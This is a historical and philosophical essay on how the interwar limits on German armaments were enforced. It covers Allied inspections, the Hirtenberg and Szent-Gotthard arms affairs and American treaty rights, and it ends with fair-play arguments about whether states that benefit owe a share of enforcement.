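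At first the Allies threatened Germany together. In July 1920 they warned that they would occupy more territory unless it cut its army to the treaty limit by January 1921. In May 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over reparations and disarmament. Germany accepted their terms each time. This unity ended in January 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations and Britain refused to join. Inspection largely stopped for the rest of the year because German officials would not work with French and Belgian officers.

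Britain and France disagreed about enforcement because Britain had less left to gain from it. Britain had worried most about the German fleet, but German crews sank most of it at Scapa Flow in June 1919. By the mid-1920s British ministers regarded Germany as disarmed for practical purposes and wanted it to recover as a trading partner. France shared a land border with Germany, which had some 60 million people. French governments saw the breaches that Britain considered minor as signs of how quickly Germany could rebuild its army.

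The Allies used their power to stay in the Rhineland once. They were due to leave the northern zone, around Cologne, in January 1925, but refused because a general inspection had found Germany still in breach. The dispute ended in a political settlement, the Locarno treaties of October 1925, in which Germany, France and Belgium promised to respect their common borders and Britain and Italy guaranteed the promise. The Allies left the Cologne zone that winter, although they had not yet settled all their complaints about disarmament.

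The control commissions left one at a time. The naval inspectors left in September 1924 and the last air inspectors in August 1926. On 12 December 1926 Germany and five of the former Allies agreed that the military commission would leave on 31 January 1927. More than a hundred questions about German compliance had been open in June 1925, and the two sides had settled more than half by the time of this agreement, according to the Office of the Historian's *General articles*. They agreed on two of the hardest, fortifications and war material, on the day the inspectors left.

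Some German breaches continued after the inspectors left. In March 1931 the Conference of Ambassadors, the committee of Allied diplomats that supervised the treaty, was still dissatisfied with how Germany was dealing with military training by private associations. France could complain that Britain had left it to carry the burden of enforcement, but it couldn't accuse Britain of breaking Part V by wanting the inspectors withdrawn.

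### The investigations the League never ordered

The Allies intended the League of Nations to take over when their own inspectors left. In September 1924 the League Council adopted a procedure for investigations under Article 213, and applied it to Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria as well as Germany. Any government in the League could send the Council information that called for an investigation. A standing committee of military officers would propose a programme each year, and at least three experts of different nationalities would carry out each local inspection. In March 1925 the Council gave these experts extensive rights of entry and search.

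Under this procedure, neutral countries that had joined the League could help at the third level by passing on what they knew, but none were required to. In June 1925 the Council wrote to the four restricted states to say it was confident of their cooperation, and none of them gave the assurance it wanted. This hardly mattered legally, because all four had already promised in the peace treaties to cooperate. But the Council kept postponing its final decisions during the Locarno negotiations, and by the time it settled the rules in December 1926, Germany had a seat on the Council. The Council never ordered an investigation in Germany.

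The League Council considered only one case under these rules. On 1 January 1928 Austrian customs officers at Szent-Gotthard, a station on the Hungarian border, seized five wagons of machine-gun parts that had come from Italy under a false description. Hungary's peace treaty banned it from importing arms. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, allied as the Little Entente largely to contain Hungary, asked the Council to act. France was their protector, and Italy played a significant part in the affair (Hamerli 2015). The Council could not establish where the parts were going. In June it expressed regret that Hungary had handled the matter without regard to its obligation to prohibit the arms trade.

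The complaints came from Hungary's neighbours, which had the most to lose from its rearmament. Distant League members had the same right to raise the case but far less reason to. Inspection in Austria was also weak by then. According to a history published by the Italian Ministry of Defence, the Allied commission there, which lasted until 1928, quietly tolerated secret stocks in its final years. Those stocks almost doubled the Austrian army's small arms and machine guns.

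### Italian rifles at Hirtenberg

Five years after Szent-Gotthard, a larger Italian arms shipment exposed the same gap in the treaties. In January 1933 it became public that a consignor in Italy had sent rifles and machine guns to two Austrian factories, one of them at Hirtenberg, south of Vienna. According to ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*, France and the Little Entente protested on 10 and 11 January that this broke the Treaty of Saint-Germain, the 1919 peace treaty with Austria. The treaty prohibited arms imports into Austria and barred Austria from making arms for other countries.

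A state can benefit from arms restrictions when it agrees to them and want them gone a decade later. Italy was a party to the treaty and had been one of its main beneficiaries, since Austria-Hungary had been its chief enemy in the war. But by 1933 Benito Mussolini's government wanted Austria and Hungary as partners against Yugoslavia and France, so a better-armed Hungary suited it.

The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, described the delivery to the House of Commons on 7 February, according to Hansard (1933), the official record of debates. The weapons were old and the factories were to recondition them. Austria replied that its authorities had consented to the delivery for this purpose. Hungary, which newspapers had named as the real destination, denied all knowledge. The country suspected of sending the arms told Britain that it could not give much information. Simon said Britain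 would regard it as a breach of the peace treaties if the arms went where some people suggested. After a member of parliament had spoken of 80,000 rifles, Simon put the number at about 50,000 in a written answer, also in Hansard.

Britain and France addressed their demand to Austria rather than Italy. Their joint note of 11 February gave Austria a fortnight to return the weapons to Italy or destroy them, according to *Italy Angered*, a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of historical newspapers. Addressing Austria fitted the narrow reading of the treaty, in which the import ban bound only the restricted state. It was also easier, because Austria was weak and needed money, while France and Britain wanted Italy's cooperation elsewhere. The French foreign ministry denied that the note was an ultimatum, but Italy resented it as a humiliation of Austria.

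According to a diplomatic correspondent of the Daily Telegraph, whose report also survives in Papers Past, Britain joined the note only to keep a minor issue from becoming an open quarrel at the League, which might damage the disarmament conference then under way. Britain also had a financial means of pressure, because Simon was speaking in a debate on guaranteeing part of an international loan to Austria. He told the House that the arms had nothing to do with Austria's finances.

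The settlement contained no finding against Italy. Hansard reports that on 20 February the Italian ambassador told Simon that Italy would take the weapons back once the factories had finished reconditioning them. Austria agreed. Simon then declined to publish the earlier diplomatic correspondence because, he said, it would revive the controversy (Hansard, 22 February). Reports from Rome claimed that Britain had accepted Italy's point of view. Time magazine reported around the same time that the head of Austria's railways had lost his job after trying to bribe a Socialist deputy so that the rifles could still go to Hungary.

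In July a junior minister, Anthony Eden, told the Commons that all the material had gone back to Italy, according to Hansard. If he was right, diplomatic pressure had enforced the restriction without sanctions or a League investigation. But two governments had chosen to apply that pressure, and they treated a signatory's shipment as a problem for the receiving country.

### The countries where German arms work continued

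In the Netherlands, Sweden and the Soviet Union, none of them party to the Treaty of Versailles, Germans continued work that Part V prohibited at home. From 1922, German shipyards owned an office in The Hague that designed submarines for foreign navies, including Turkey's and Finland's. The German steelmaker Krupp held a large stake in Bofors, the Swedish arms manufacturer. Until 1933, the Soviet Union hosted German military training, including a flying school at Lipetsk and a tank school at Kazan.

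Under the law of the 1920s, the Dutch and Swedish governments had no clear duty to stop this work. A treaty bound only its parties, so Part V placed no obligations on them. In 1926 the Permanent Court of International Justice applied the same rule to rights, holding that Poland could not rely on the armistice of 1918, which it had not signed. The Netherlands and Sweden had joined the League in 1920 and so had accepted its Covenant, which formed Part I of the treaty, but joining did not make them parties to the rest. Article 8 of the Covenant committed members to the general aim of reducing armaments and to exchanging information about their own, but it did not oblige them to police Germany's.

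General international law added little. The Hague Conventions of 1907 did not require a neutral state to stop private companies from exporting arms to countries at war, so it would have been odd to infer a stricter rule for peacetime. The best contrary argument came from the Swiss arbitrator Max Huber's 1928 award on the island of Palmas, which set out a state's duty to protect other states' rights within its territory, an early version of the duty in the *Corfu Channel* case. Both duties covered only acts that violated another state's rights, and a submarine design drawn for the Finnish navy violated no right that the host state had to protect.

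In Article 179 of Part V, Germany had promised to stop its nationals from giving military instruction abroad. A German instructor at Lipetsk therefore put Germany in breach, whatever duties his hosts had. When the Allies complained about such work abroad, they had a firm legal claim against Germany but none against the host state.

The Netherlands, a neutral, had already refused a direct request based on the treaty. Under Article 227 the Allies were to ask it to hand over the former German emperor, Wilhelm II, for trial, and they did so in January 1920. The Dutch government refused, replying that it was not a party to the treaty and that its own laws and its tradition of asylum determined its duties. It also refused a second request. But out of prudence rather than duty, it assigned Wilhelm a place of residence and undertook to keep watch on him, which met part of the Allies' concern.

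In the mid-1930s, Sweden tightened its rules on arms manufacture and the ownership of arms companies because its politicians objected to foreign control of the country's weapons industry. Krupp gave up its Bofors shares. By then Germany was rearming at home, and the change did little for the states that Part V had been meant to protect.

The Soviet Union had even less reason to accept a duty to help enforce the limits. The Allies had not invited its government to the peace conference, and Soviet leaders condemned the treaty as an act of plunder. A disarmed Germany made their western border safer, but they gained more directly from German training and technology. On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the military cooperation between the two countries, and later that month the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced it in the German parliament. The Allies still withdrew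 their inspectors on the agreed date in January 1927.

The Netherlands and Sweden benefited from the restrictions on German arms, but their firms also profited from German work that evaded them. Most of Europe shared the added safety anyway, while only the countries that let the work in gained the orders and technical knowledge. An appeal to their interest in a disarmed Germany would have had to outweigh these gains.

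### Germany's claim to equality

Germany argued that the states benefiting from its disarmament were obliged to disarm too. The claim predates the treaty. In January 1918, President Woodrow Wilson called in the fourth of his Fourteen Points for guarantees "given and taken" that nations would reduce their armaments. Germany and the Allies accepted the Fourteen Points as the basis of peace before the armistice. Burns and Urquidi (1968) conclude in *Disarmament in Perspective* that Point Four implied a mutual obligation, and that the notes the two sides exchanged before the armistice did not change this. They also observe that neither side raised disarmament as a separate issue in those notes, so it is unclear how firm a bargain either side thought it had made.

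Germany could draw a second argument from the preamble to Part V and a third from the Allies' explanation of the arms limits. In their June 1919 reply to German objections, the Allies wrote that these limits were also first steps toward a general reduction of armaments. This helped them defend terms that might otherwise have looked like mere punishment. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the World Wars* similarly says of Wilson's policy that even a vague commitment to general disarmament would justify restrictions on Germany.

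Allied governments answered that the preamble stated a purpose. It set no date or figure and did not make Germany's obligations depend on what others did. France added that it could not disarm until it had reliable security guarantees. The Allies could also point to the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which had restricted their own warships. According to ibiblio's *Disarmament Discussions 1932-1934*, these were the principal steps before the first general disarmament conference opened in February 1932. Armies and air forces still had no general limit more than twelve years after Versailles.

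Under the League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), prepared for that conference, the parties would agree to limit their armaments and "so far as possible" to reduce them. Article 53 preserved the limits in earlier treaties, so Germany would have remained under Part V while the other states negotiated their own ceilings. Germany rejected this arrangement and stayed away from the conference for several months in 1932. It returned after Britain, France, Italy and the United States agreed in December that it should have equal rights within a system that gave security to all nations. Germany relied on the promise of equal rights, while France relied on the requirement of security.

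Hitler took over an argument that democratic German governments had made. In May 1933 he said Germany had a moral right to equality because it had carried out the treaties, and in October he left both the Disarmament Conference and the League. The complaint that the other powers had not disarmed had substance, but it was a weak legal excuse for rearming. Germany had violated Part V since 1920, and Article 164 provided a lawful way to change the limits on its weapons. Under that article, the limits would stay in force after Germany joined the League until the Council modified them, and Germany had promised to observe the Council's decisions. France might have vetoed any change, but that gave Germany no right to make the change alone.

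Germany's claim also applied to only some of the states that benefited from its disarmament. The Allies had written the preamble, so Germany could at least hold them to its spirit. Switzerland and the Netherlands had offered Germany nothing in return for disarming, so a German claim on them would have had to rest on the Covenant or on fairness.

### The condemnation and the naval agreement of 1935

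In March 1935 Germany stopped hiding its rearmament. On 9 March it told foreign air attachés that it had an air force, and claimed that Britain and France had already accepted the force in February by inviting Germany to negotiate an air pact. On 16 March it restored conscription. Hitler's justification, reproduced on ibiblio, was that Germany had met its obligations under Versailles and the victors had not met theirs.

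France took the matter to the League Council and asked whether security pacts were still worth negotiating if breaking a treaty had "no consequences other than moral reprobation". On 17 April the Council condemned the German action and declared that no state can free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the consent of the other parties. Denmark, which had been neutral in the war, abstained. The Soviet Union, which had closed the German schools on its territory less than two years earlier, voted in favour. The Council also set up a committee to consider economic measures against states that broke such treaties in future, but it imposed none on Germany. Germany replied that the Council's members had no right to set themselves up as its judges.

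Britain then negotiated with Germany alone. On 18 June 1935 the two governments agreed that Germany could build a fleet up to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. They also allowed it submarines, which Versailles had banned. British ministers reasoned that Germany would build ships in any case and that a limit it had accepted was better than one it ignored. France, which had not consented, objected that Britain could not release Germany from obligations it owed to all the parties.

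The French objection was sound in law, and the Council, with Britain's vote, had stated the principle only two months before. Britain could give up its own right to insist on the naval clauses, but not France's. Two later arrangements with Bulgaria, which was under similar limits, followed this distinction. In July 1938 Greece, Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia waived the limits "so far as they are concerned", and Britain separately said that it no longer intended to rely on them. But in practice the Anglo-German agreement ended the naval restriction on Germany for everyone, since France could not enforce it at sea without Britain. Britain, the state most able to enforce the restriction, had replaced a limit that protected many states with one designed around its own fleet.

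The victors had a duty under Locarno to enforce one restriction. Versailles prohibited German forces in the Rhineland, and at Locarno Britain and Italy promised to help France and Belgium if Germany flagrantly violated that ban. After German troops entered the zone on 7 March 1936, the League Council found that Germany had broken both treaties. France did not send in troops, and neither guarantor tried to make the Germans leave. Britain offered France and Belgium military staff talks and a renewed promise of help if Germany attacked them.

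## The United States and German disarmament: treaty rights without a duty to enforce

The victors who ratified the Treaty of Versailles promised little help in enforcing German disarmament, and the United States promised none. Its separate peace with Germany, the Treaty of Berlin, still gave it much the same legal claim to a disarmed Germany as Britain or France had. Between 1921 and 1935, American officials helped enforce that claim only when they chose to, and they nearly always described their help as policy rather than a legal duty.

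### What the Treaty of Berlin gave and what it left out

Congress settled the main terms before the United States and Germany signed the Treaty of Berlin. Its joint resolution of 2 July 1921 ended the state of war and reserved to the United States all the rights and advantages it had gained from the armistice, from fighting in the war and from the Treaty of Versailles, "together with the right to enforce the same". In Article I of the Treaty of Berlin, Germany agreed to grant everything the resolution listed. The treaty came into force on 11 November 1921, with effect from 2 July, according to the U.S. State Department's *Part IV.—German Rights and Interests Outside Germany*.

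Under Article II of its treaty with Germany, the United States took the rights in Part V of the Versailles treaty, on disarmament, and in Part XIV, which covered the occupation of the Rhineland, along with those in most of the economic and financial parts. It accepted no obligations under the parts on labour, the League of Nations, Germany's borders and the political settlement of Europe. In September 1922 the U.S. State Department reissued the treaty with Germany as a 121-page pamphlet. It annexed the parts of the Versailles treaty that gave the United States rights and left out those the United States had disclaimed.

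The Treaty of Berlin allowed but did not require the United States to enforce German disarmament, and it did not specify how the United States might do so. Part XIV offered one means, since it allowed troops to stay in the Rhineland if Germany broke the treaty. American soldiers had been there since the armistice, but the United States withdrew them in January 1923, the month France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr.

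The League could not require the United States to help enforce German disarmament either. Under Article II, no League decision bound the United States unless it expressly agreed. This exemption covered the League clauses in Part V, so if the League Council had ordered an investigation in Germany, the United States would not have had to supply an inspector or any information.

The treaty attached one condition to the American rights in Part V. The United States had to use them "in a manner consistent with the rights accorded to Germany under such provisions". This resembles Article 36(2) of the later Vienna Convention, under which a state using a treaty right must respect the conditions attached to it. The condition protected Germany, not the other victors. It would have stopped Washington from demanding that Germany limit its army to fewer than 100,000 men, for example, but it gave France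 no grounds for demanding American help with inspections.

The condition could have created a conflict if the League Council had raised Germany's military limits, as Article 164 of the Versailles treaty allowed. The Council's decision would not have bound the United States, but it would have given Germany a right under Part V to a larger army, and the condition required the United States to respect such rights. The Council never raised the limits, so nobody had to resolve the conflict.

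The United States probably did not accept the single duty that Part V placed on the victors, which was not to employ Germans as military instructors. Article II gives the United States only "rights and advantages", and the victors had made their promise about instructors to one another. A weaker argument for the opposite view is that Article II disclaims obligations under several parts of the Versailles treaty but does not disclaim Part V as a whole.

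The United States quickly used the treaty rights that benefited it. German authorities had destroyed seven airships in 1919 rather than deliver them to the Allies. In December 1921, a month after the Treaty of Berlin came into force, the Allied Conference of Ambassadors approved an American request to let a German factory at Friedrichshafen build one more large airship before the factory's destruction. In May 1922 the Conference ordered Germany to pay 9.55 million gold marks for five of the lost airships. The United States received about 3.03 million, the largest share, according to the U.S. State Department's *Air clauses*.

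### Davis's offer at the Disarmament Conference

By 1933 the French worried more that the United States would interfere with League sanctions than that it would fail to help. If League members cut off trade with an aggressor, American merchants might insist on their neutral right to keep supplying it. According to ibiblio, France said it could not reduce its own forces unless Britain and the United States joined a system of collective security that would hold Germany to its arms limits.

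Norman Davis, the head of the American delegation at the Disarmament Conference in Geneva, replied on 22 May. His speech, published as *Address Delivered by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1933), promised that if the powers agreed to a general reduction of armaments, the United States would consult them whenever a threat to peace arose. If they then found that a state had broken the peace in violation of its obligations, and took measures against it, the United States would "refrain from any action tending to defeat such collective effort", provided that it agreed with the verdict.

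This was help at the first level, which means not assisting evasion. The next day Davis showed the other delegations a draft that went slightly further, as he reported to Washington in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. Under this draft, the United States would also "withhold protection from its citizens" if they undermined the collective action. An American shipowner who tried to run a blockade could expect no help from the navy, but his government would not have stopped him from sailing, as the second level requires.

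The offer would also have done little against rearmament, because the draft applied only to breaches of the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty in which states renounced war. If Germany secretly built bombers but attacked nobody, it would break Part V without triggering the American promise. Even after an attack, the United States would use its own "independent judgment" to decide who was guilty. Davis proposed to put the offer in a unilateral declaration attached to the American ratification, which would let Washington control the wording.

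Davis said in his speech that the parties to the peace treaties had a duty to reduce their own armaments by stages. He said the United States was "not bound by the provisions or the implications" of those treaties and would reduce its forces because its people wished to. But he included his own country when he said that "we cannot shirk the duty" of choosing disarmament over a new arms race, and he promised that the United States would "accept its just share of responsibility" for making disarmament succeed. These remarks come close to admitting that fairness required something of the United States, but he was talking about a future agreement on everyone's weapons and did not apply the idea to the existing limits on Germany.

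He offered more help with verification. He told the conference that the United States was prepared to help design a system of supervision and take part in it, which would have been help at the third level. In early June he accepted a French plan for automatic and continuous supervision. But he refused France's request that the parties promise to use "necessary means and pressure to ensure execution of the treaty". According to the Taranaki Daily News' *Exclusion of America* (1933), a press report from London, he asked for a way to exempt the United States from any such implied obligation. American sources said their country would consult others about a violation but was unwilling to "underwrite the honesty of any nation".

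A promise to use pressure could have meant sanctions or force, the fourth and fifth levels. In May 1934, Davis told the conference that the United States would make no commitment to use its armed forces in any dispute anywhere. France could have had American inspectors without any American promise to act on what they found. This met only part of France's concern, because in the 1920s inspectors had found German breaches and the Allies had disagreed about what to do.

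### The Senate and the arms embargo

The Roosevelt administration wanted the power to do more than Davis promised. On 5 April 1933 the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, asked Congress to let the president ban arms exports to any country he named. The president would first have to find that the shipments might encourage the use of force in an international dispute, and secure the cooperation of any other governments he thought necessary. He could then have joined an embargo against only the aggressor. This would have combined the second level of help, control over American firms, with the fourth, because withholding weapons from one side penalizes that side.

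Hull asked for discretion and did not claim that the United States owed anyone an embargo. According to ibiblio's *Warnings of Danger 1933-1935*, he wrote that the president's action, if any, would depend on the circumstances of each case. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the Committee On Foreign Relations* (1933), he added that an embargo would achieve little in many conflicts, and that the president would do nothing in those cases. The administration also assured the senators that it would not act against one side without firm guarantees of cooperation from other countries.

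President Hoover had asked for a similar power a few months earlier. The Senate approved it without opposition, but Senator Bingham of Connecticut then had the vote reconsidered and defeated the bill. The War Department and the arms manufacturers had opposed the bill, according to the Nye Committee (1936), a Senate inquiry into the arms industry.

Hull's version passed the House of Representatives, but in late May the Senate Foreign Relations Committee changed it so that any embargo would have to apply to all countries at war. Senator Johnson, who had insisted on the change, said it preserved American neutrality. A week after Davis's speech, the Evening Post's *Crux in Congress* (1933) reported that many senators thought the change left his pledge "qualified if not nullified".

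The senators somewhat overstated the effect on Davis's pledge. He had promised not to obstruct other countries' measures, and the United States could still keep that promise without a new law. But the administration lost the means of joining those measures. An embargo on both sides could even help an aggressor that had already stocked up on weapons, since its victim would lose its American supplies when it needed them. Hull said on 29 May that neither he nor the president agreed with the amendment. The Senate later passed the amended resolution, but it never became law.

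Congress did pass an arms embargo in the Neutrality Act of August 1935. It applied to all belligerents, and its supporters mainly wanted to keep the United States out of another European war. The act also introduced licences for arms exports, which gave the government a means of providing the second level of help. It had lacked this means when Germany sought aircraft two years earlier.

### The aircraft Germany wanted for its police

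On 15 July 1933 the German air minister told the British air attaché in Berlin that he wanted to buy 25 to 50 British aircraft for the police. A 1926 Paris agreement, under which the Allies had withdrawn their air inspectors, let 50 German police officers hold pilots' licences but banned the police from having aircraft. Ten days later, Britain told Germany it could not allow the sale. When Anthony Eden reported this to the House of Commons, another member asked whether America or Italy would sell Germany the aircraft instead, according to Hansard (1933).

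The British government had the same worry. On 4 August its chargé d'affaires in Washington asked whether the United States would request that its manufacturers refuse such sales. Britain hoped that France, Italy, Belgium and Czechoslovakia would do the same.

William Phillips, the under secretary of state, answered on 10 August. His *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Phillips)* records that he told the chargé no law prohibited American companies from exporting arms to Germany, but that for some years it had been American policy to dissuade them if the occasion arose. He expected this to work because the government was the aircraft makers' best customer and they would not want to displease it. He also suggested that Britain not put its request in a formal note. The chargé called the answer perfectly satisfactory.

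Phillips was in effect offering help at the second level, since the US government would try to stop American firms from supplying what Germany could not lawfully have. He described this as policy and did not mention the Treaty of Berlin in his record of the conversation. He also discouraged a formal note, so he avoided having to answer one, and Britain had no written American undertaking to rely on later.

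Britain tried again on 19 October, five days after Germany had walked out of the Disarmament Conference. By then six European countries had agreed to a British proposal to require Germany's written assurance that it was fulfilling its treaty obligations. The United States declined on 27 October, replying that its own procedure would achieve what Britain wanted. On 21 November the Italian ambassador said that his country's position matched the American one, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*.

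The exchange appears in the same list under a heading that describes the American action as "similar to that taken by other powers". The aims were similar, but under the British scheme suppliers would have had a German promise to cite if the aircraft ended up in an air force. The American procedure depended on companies cooperating voluntarily, and no one outside the government could check whether officials had asked them to.

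### What American companies sold to Germany

A year later the Nye Committee, chaired by Senator Gerald Nye of North Dakota, heard evidence on how well dissuasion had worked. Time reported that United Aircraft, a large American manufacturer, had done $59,000 of business in Germany from 1930 to 1933. Its German business then rose to $272,000 in 1933 and to $1,445,000 in the first eight months of 1934, about eight times the 1933 monthly rate. Germany's largest purchases were Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines, sold separately from any aircraft.

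The committee concluded that the company was helping Germany rearm in violation of the Treaty of Versailles. Company officials replied that the sales were commercial but admitted that Germany could put the equipment to military use. They also said that the American Navy and War Departments had approved the shipments, according to the New Zealand Herald's *German Aviation* (1934). Meanwhile, Hull had been telling inquirers that the government would view exports of military aircraft to Germany with "grave disapproval".

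The word "commercial" mattered legally because the Allies had let Germany resume importing civil aircraft and engines in 1922, so selling an engine for an airliner did not help Germany break the treaty. The sales figures cannot prove where each engine went, but airlines alone are unlikely to explain such a sudden rise in orders while Germany was secretly building the air force it announced in March 1935.

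The claim that the armed services approved the sales undermines Phillips's prediction more seriously. He was right that aircraft companies depended on the government, since the Nye Committee found that they sold most of their output to the military, but he had not considered that the government might also depend on them. The committee found that the War Department encouraged sales of modern equipment abroad because it wanted the manufacturers to stay in business in case of another war. If United Aircraft's account was true, selling to Germany had not displeased its best customer, the military, and the State Department's disapproval mattered little.

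Until then, American leaders had opposed German rearmament without relying on the Treaty of Berlin. In May 1933 President Roosevelt told Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the German central bank, that the United States would insist that Germany's armaments stay as they were. In October Hull told the German ambassador that his government would not join a plan for others to rearm. Although the United States had a treaty right specifically against Germany, Hull added that this view did not refer to any particular country, according to his *Memorandum by the Secretary of State Regarding a Conversation* (1933).

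The State Department invoked that right in a press release in September 1934, the month of the hearings. It said that importing military aircraft into Germany would violate "the treaty rights of this Government", and that the German police's possession or use of aircraft also violated them. *German Rearmament and United States Treaty Rights* (1935), an editorial comment published by the American Society of International Law, reproduces the passage. The release relied on Articles 170 and 198 of the Versailles treaty, which banned arms imports and a German air force. Neither article mentions police aircraft. The State Department seems to have read the more detailed rules of the 1926 agreement into Article 198, and so to have claimed the benefit of terms that the other victors had negotiated.

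The release spoke in terms of rights and assigned the breach to Germany. If United Aircraft's engines ended up in German bombers, then, oddly, Germany had legally wronged the United States by importing what an American company had sold it. The release did not acknowledge any American duty to prevent the sale.

The committee's findings on the chemical industry concern the third level of help, sharing information. In 1924, German companies began making and exporting military powder in violation of the peace treaties. The American chemical company du Pont and the British company Nobel, which later became part of Imperial Chemical Industries, knew about it, but nobody told the State Department. Du Pont's officials explained that the violation had been allowed to continue because of the close commercial ties between the British and German chemical companies.

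The United States had never promised to monitor Germany, so Du Pont's silence did not put it in breach of duty. The silence did make it harder for the United States to use its right to enforce, because a government cannot protest about a violation it has not heard of. Allied military inspectors were still working in Germany in 1924, so the State Department could have passed the information to them if Du Pont had reported it.

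Discouraging exports also did not prevent American companies from licensing production in Germany, which was simpler because only designs and payments had to cross the Atlantic. United Aircraft licensed a German company to build its engines, and Sperry Gyroscope did the same with its own equipment. The Nye Committee judged that such licences "nullified" the embargoes on countries such as Germany. It presumably meant the prohibitions in the peace treaties, since Phillips had said that American law contained none.

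The committee was hostile to the arms industry, and many people remember it for the theory that arms makers had drawn the United States into the First World War. The historian David Shorten, in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924*, argues that it concentrated on more recent events, including the rearmament of Germany. The committee's sales figures and findings about licences are separate from its views about why the United States entered the war. Its conclusion about what United Aircraft was helping Germany to do deserves more caution, because it depends on how Germany used the engines.

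### The response to German conscription

In a speech in February 1935, Hull listed four supports for a lasting peace. One was that the United States should not interfere with measures against a deliberate violator of the peace. This first level of help was therefore still American policy a month before Germany rearmed openly, even though Davis had made it conditional on a disarmament agreement that was never reached.

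On 16 March, the day Hitler proclaimed conscription, UPI's *Hitler orders military conscription in Germany* (1935) observed that the new law plainly violated the military clauses of the Versailles treaty, although neither the law nor the proclamation expressly renounced them. The law also violated the Treaty of Berlin.

Two days later a Belgian diplomat, Prince Eugène de Ligne, called on Pierrepont Moffat, who ran the State Department's division for Western Europe. De Ligne hoped the United States would publicly express its dismay, and he appealed to its moral influence in Europe, not to any obligation. Moffat wrote in his *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Western European Affairs (Moffat)* that he thought Americans took the breach of a treaty very seriously and wanted peace in Europe. But he thought they did not want to concern themselves with how Europe kept that peace and, above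 all, did not want to become involved in a European conflict.

Hull stressed the sanctity of treaties to reporters on 22 March. According to the Evening Post's *American Attitude Set Out* (1935), he was also implicitly denying a report that the United States had decided to have nothing more to do with the Versailles treaty. But he was not expected to consider a formal protest before the European governments had met.

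The United States never sent the protest. On 19 April, two days after the League Council had condemned Germany, the Romanian minister in Washington asked Moffat whether the United States still planned to send one, as Phillips had told him some weeks earlier it might. Moffat replied that newspapers in the United States and abroad had widely reported Hull's statement, and that some foreign governments had circulated it to their members. He said the statement had served its main purpose of making the American view known, so the department would probably take no further action.

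A formal protest would not have been a sanction or imposed any other burden on Germany. Its main value would have been to record that the United States still claimed its rights. Hull's statement partly did this, since Germany could hardly argue afterwards that Washington had consented to German rearmament. Romania and Belgium, whose security depended far more on the limits on German arms, had asked the United States only to assert its own treaty right, and they had to request even that as a favour.

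## Whether fairness requires a state that benefits to share the work of enforcement

Belgium and Romania had no legal claim to American help against German rearmament. But they could have argued that the United States was unfair to claim the advantages of German disarmament while other countries enforced it. Philosophers have debated arguments of this kind since the 1950s, mostly to explain why citizens should obey the laws of their own country.

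### The fair play principle

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was the first to state the argument concisely, in 1955. He wrote that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, those who have kept the rules have "a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". John Rawls, the American political philosopher, developed the idea in 1964 and called it the duty of fair play. Simmons quotes both versions in *Justification and Legitimacy*.

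1. A group cooperates in a scheme that is just and benefits all its members.
2. The scheme produces its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
3. Cooperation requires a sacrifice from each member, or at least restricts each member's freedom.
4. Someone who does not cooperate can still share in the benefits if nearly all the others do.
5. A particular person has accepted the benefits.
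6. That person therefore has a duty to do their part and not to take the benefits for free.

Hart's version is broader because it requires only that the person has benefited and has no condition that the scheme be just. Both differences matter for arms restrictions, since a state with a disarmed neighbour has benefited but may not have accepted anything, and the terms that victors impose may not be just.

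Simmons thinks the second premise is unnecessary. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. A resident who waters anyway still takes advantage of the neighbours who obey. By the same reasoning, a government cannot excuse itself from an arms embargo merely because the embargo works without it.

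### Benefits that nobody asked for

The best-known attack on the principle appears in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines that some of your neighbours find a public address system and assign each of the 365 local adults, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories over it. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the broadcasts. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take it, because you may have preferred all along to have no broadcasts and keep your day. He adds that people cannot throw books into your house and then demand payment for them.

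One could repair the principle by requiring that the benefits to a person exceed the burden of doing their share. Nozick finds this inadequate because the person who gains least might still have to do as much as those who treasure the broadcasts. Someone who wants a different kind of programme would also, by taking a turn, make the existing one harder to change. Both objections apply to arms control. By the mid-1920s Britain had less to gain than France from further inspection of Germany. A government that wants all countries to disarm may fear that helping to police one country's limits will make general limits less likely.

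Simmons avoids Nozick's examples by insisting that a person must accept a benefit, not merely receive it. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you stronger and cleverer, you have received a benefit without accepting it. To accept a benefit, you must have wanted it or tried to get it, or at least not have tried to avoid it.

This requirement excludes many people who benefit from public services. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains that, for Simmons, people who call on emergency services may acquire a duty of fair play, but people cannot really accept or decline the security that police and armed forces provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) adds that Simmons thinks people can accept even an unavoidable benefit if they believe it is worth what it requires of them and know that a cooperative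 scheme provides it. He doubts that many citizens meet this test, because they tend to see public services as something they buy from the government with their taxes.

George Klosko, the principle's leading defender, replies that some goods are so necessary that we can presume people want them. In his view, recipients owe a contribution if the good is worth its cost to them and indispensable for a satisfactory life, and if the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (Klosko 2025) contrasts national defence with a public radio station that asks its listeners for $10 a month. A listener can reasonably answer that the programmes are worth less than that and that life would go on without them, but hardly anyone could say the same about protection from invasion.

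Simmons answers that Klosko has presented a different duty as fairness. If the obligation arises because the good is necessary, people may just have a natural duty to help supply essential goods. The distinction affects who could complain about a state that did nothing to enforce arms restrictions. The people in danger could complain if the state had a natural duty to protect them, while the states that carry the burden of enforcement could complain if it had a duty of fair play.

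### What makes free riding unfair

Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, asks what is unfair about free riding that harms no one. He starts with a passenger who does not pay her fare on buses that rely on honesty. He argues that she acts unfairly by treating herself as a special case, since she is unwilling to pay but benefits only because others are willing.

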